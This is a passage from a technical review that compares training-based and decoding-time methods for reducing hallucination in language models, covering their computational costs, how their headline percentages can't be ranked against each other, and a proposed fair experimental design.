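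|---|---|---|---|
| Neural diversity | Training | +14.6% | +0.2% |
| Context-aware decoding | Generation | +4.1% | +1.2% |
| Disagreement regularisation | Training | +1.7% | −1.1% |
| Activation decoding | Generation | +1.5% | −2.6% |

This directly compares training and control, but it doesn't show that training is generally better. On the hallucination tests, disagreement regularisation, the other training method, gained only slightly more than activation decoding and less than context-aware decoding. The 14.6% gain was also measured with the number of streams varying from test to test. With four streams throughout, the gain was 12.8%.

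The tests are a bigger problem. Three of the six come from HaluEval, where a model judges whether a given text contains a fabrication. Random guessing would score about 0.5, and the best scores with neural diversity were 0.45 to 0.52. An improvement from 0.40 to 0.50 on the summarisation test may only mean that the model went from worse than chance to about chance. On three tests of factual recall, a single stream worked best.

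Chakrabarti and Balachundhar also replaced activations in one stream with those from another to test whether diversity caused the gains. Scores fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points, less than the reported standard errors, although their paired tests gave very small p-values. The method is an interesting way to reduce variance, but these experiments don't show that it reduces fabrication in text the model writes.

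### What each approach costs

Training and control differ most in when they need extra work and who can do it.

| Ground | Control during generation | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Little for a fixed rule; labelled text for a probe | Many sampled responses, each checked by a verifier |
| Extra work per answer | Almost none for a linear probe; a second, larger model for variance contraction | None for abstention alone; more if the model learns to reason first |
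| Access | Probabilities or activations at each token | Weights |
| Detector or oracle | Needed for most answers | Needed only during training |
| Changing the strength | Possible for each request | Usually requires another training run |
| Switching off | Immediate | Requires the old weights |

The choice between training and a controller depends partly on how many answers the model will write. Suppose training takes 5,000 hours on one graphics processor and an ordinary answer takes 10 seconds. A controller that adds 11% to each answer, as REAL sampling's helper did, would use as much computing time as the training after about 16 million answers. An oracle that adds eight times the model's own work would do so after 225,000. A company with millions of users may therefore prefer training, while a hospital that writes a few hundred reports a day may prefer a controller.

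Verification makes training require much more computation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 32 processors to check claims, 32 for training and eight to generate responses. Their improved program verified a response in less than five seconds, compared with two minutes for the original. The binary reward is based on checking the whole response at once, and Chen, Asai and colleagues measured two to four times the throughput of checking each claim.

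Trained models can also take longer to answer. The factual reasoning model writes out its reasoning before each answer, which the original Llama did not do by default. Neural diversity takes about 1.1 times as long per answer. By contrast, the binary reward led to shorter responses, which take less time to write.

Decoding-time controllers and training can both lose right answers. The controller that stopped a response at the probe's first alarm removed 46 to 71% of them. Training with the binary reward lost about 12% on PopQA, and TruthRL without documents lost 3% for Llama and 18% for Qwen2.5-7B. These results favour training, but the probe was tested on harder questions and with one threshold, which may explain part of the difference.

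Training is more likely to harm a model's other skills, because the new weights affect every answer. A controller with a good trigger leaves most text unchanged, and an operator can turn it off for fiction or code. On unfamiliar topics, a controller's threshold may be wrong for its signal, and a trained model may abstain too often or too rarely. An operator can correct the threshold with a few hundred labelled responses, but correcting the model requires more training.

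Training with open rubrics could let an operator adjust a model's caution without retraining it. The model would have to learn to follow the penalty stated in each prompt, an ability Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. This would also help people who can use a commercial model only through its interface and can't change its weights or decoding.

### Why the published percentages can't be ranked

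The headline figures measure different things, even when they all have a percent sign.

| Work | Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 39.3% | Relative fall in the share of unsupported claims |
| Binary reward | 44.4% | Fall in wrong answers on PopQA, in percentage points |
| TruthRL | 40.1% | Fall in wrong answers, in points, from a fine-tuned model |
| Factual reasoning | 23.1 points | Rise in the share of supported claims |
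| Neural diversity | 14.6% | Relative rise in test scores |

The figure for TruthRL is measured against the model fine-tuned on reference answers, which made more errors than the original model. Compared with the original, wrong answers fell by 35.3 points, or 65% in relative terms. The binary reward's 44.4-point fall on PopQA is a relative fall of 62%.

The choice between a rate and a count matters just as much. With the binary reward, the share of unsupported claims in biographies fell by 40%, while the number of unsupported claims per biography in the same responses fell by 76%, from about 21 to 5. The 35 to 74% reduction that Chakrabarti reports for variance contraction is a relative fall in a rate, for the best setting on each model and only for the later part of the response, so it can't be ranked against either figure.

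Rates for commercial models have the same problem. The blog Live in the Future lists results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, for three models that their makers have since replaced. It gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which add up to more than 100%. The hallucination rate is probably the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly, which is 0.65 wrong answers for every right one. The blog reports 1.5 because it divides 86 by 57.

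The same list gives hallucination rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the denominator is the same, these rates mostly measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, and they don't predict how many claims in an ordinary response will be false. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar cite the 91% rate that OpenAI reported for its small open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B. That figure also comes from factual benchmarks, not everyday use.

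### Moving a controller into the weights

Researchers could also combine training with control by generating responses with a controller, verifying them and training the model to write the successful ones without it. The oracle or detector would then no longer have to run beside the model, so the extra computation would happen once instead of with every answer.

Results from ordinary fine-tuning suggest that this would work unevenly. Chen, Asai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the most accurate of its eight responses to each prompt, and the average share of unsupported claims fell only from 61.9% to 60.9%. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in a similar way, using ten responses, and the share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 55.9%. But their examples also taught the model to reason before it answered, and the number of supported claims fell by a quarter.

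A controller's corrections may be harder to learn than good responses in general. Whole texts contain the corrected town but not the alarm that preceded it, so a model trained on them may learn to name Trondheim for Tveitnes without learning when a town's name is likely to be wrong. Training on the changed next-token distributions would preserve more of this information, because they show how the controller adjusted each candidate at the risky position.

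### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would use three versions of one open-weight model: the original, one trained with a factual reward, and one trained for the same length of time without it. Each version would write responses without a controller, with a real controller, and with a sham controller that intervenes equally often but at random positions. The sham would show whether the controller's choice of positions matters. The third version would separate the effect of the reward from that of additional training.

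All nine combinations would answer the same new prompts, including some on topics that neither the training nor the controller's tuning had covered. A verifier not used in the reward or the detector would check the claims, and people would check a sample without knowing which system wrote each answer. Researchers would count supported claims, unsupported claims and refusals, and measure performance on other skills and total computing time. They would vary the strength of both approaches, then compare fabrications at equal numbers of supported claims.

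The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose 30% of claims are unsupported and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27%. If the claims were independent, each combination would need about 3,500 claims. But claims in the same response tend to be right or wrong together, so with 20 claims per response and a correlation of 0.25 between them, each combination would need about 1,000 responses. Using the same prompts for every combination should reduce that number.

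The combined version would be especially informative because it would show whether training and control remove the same fabrications. If training alone leaves 60% of the original fabrications and control alone leaves 70%, using both would leave 42% if their effects were independent. A result near 60% would mean that the controller mostly catches errors that training already removes. Prasad and colleagues came closest to this design, and found that training and insertion each added about 25 points whether or not the other was present. However, their training taught the model to correct flagged claims, so the same may not hold for a model trained to avoid making such claims.
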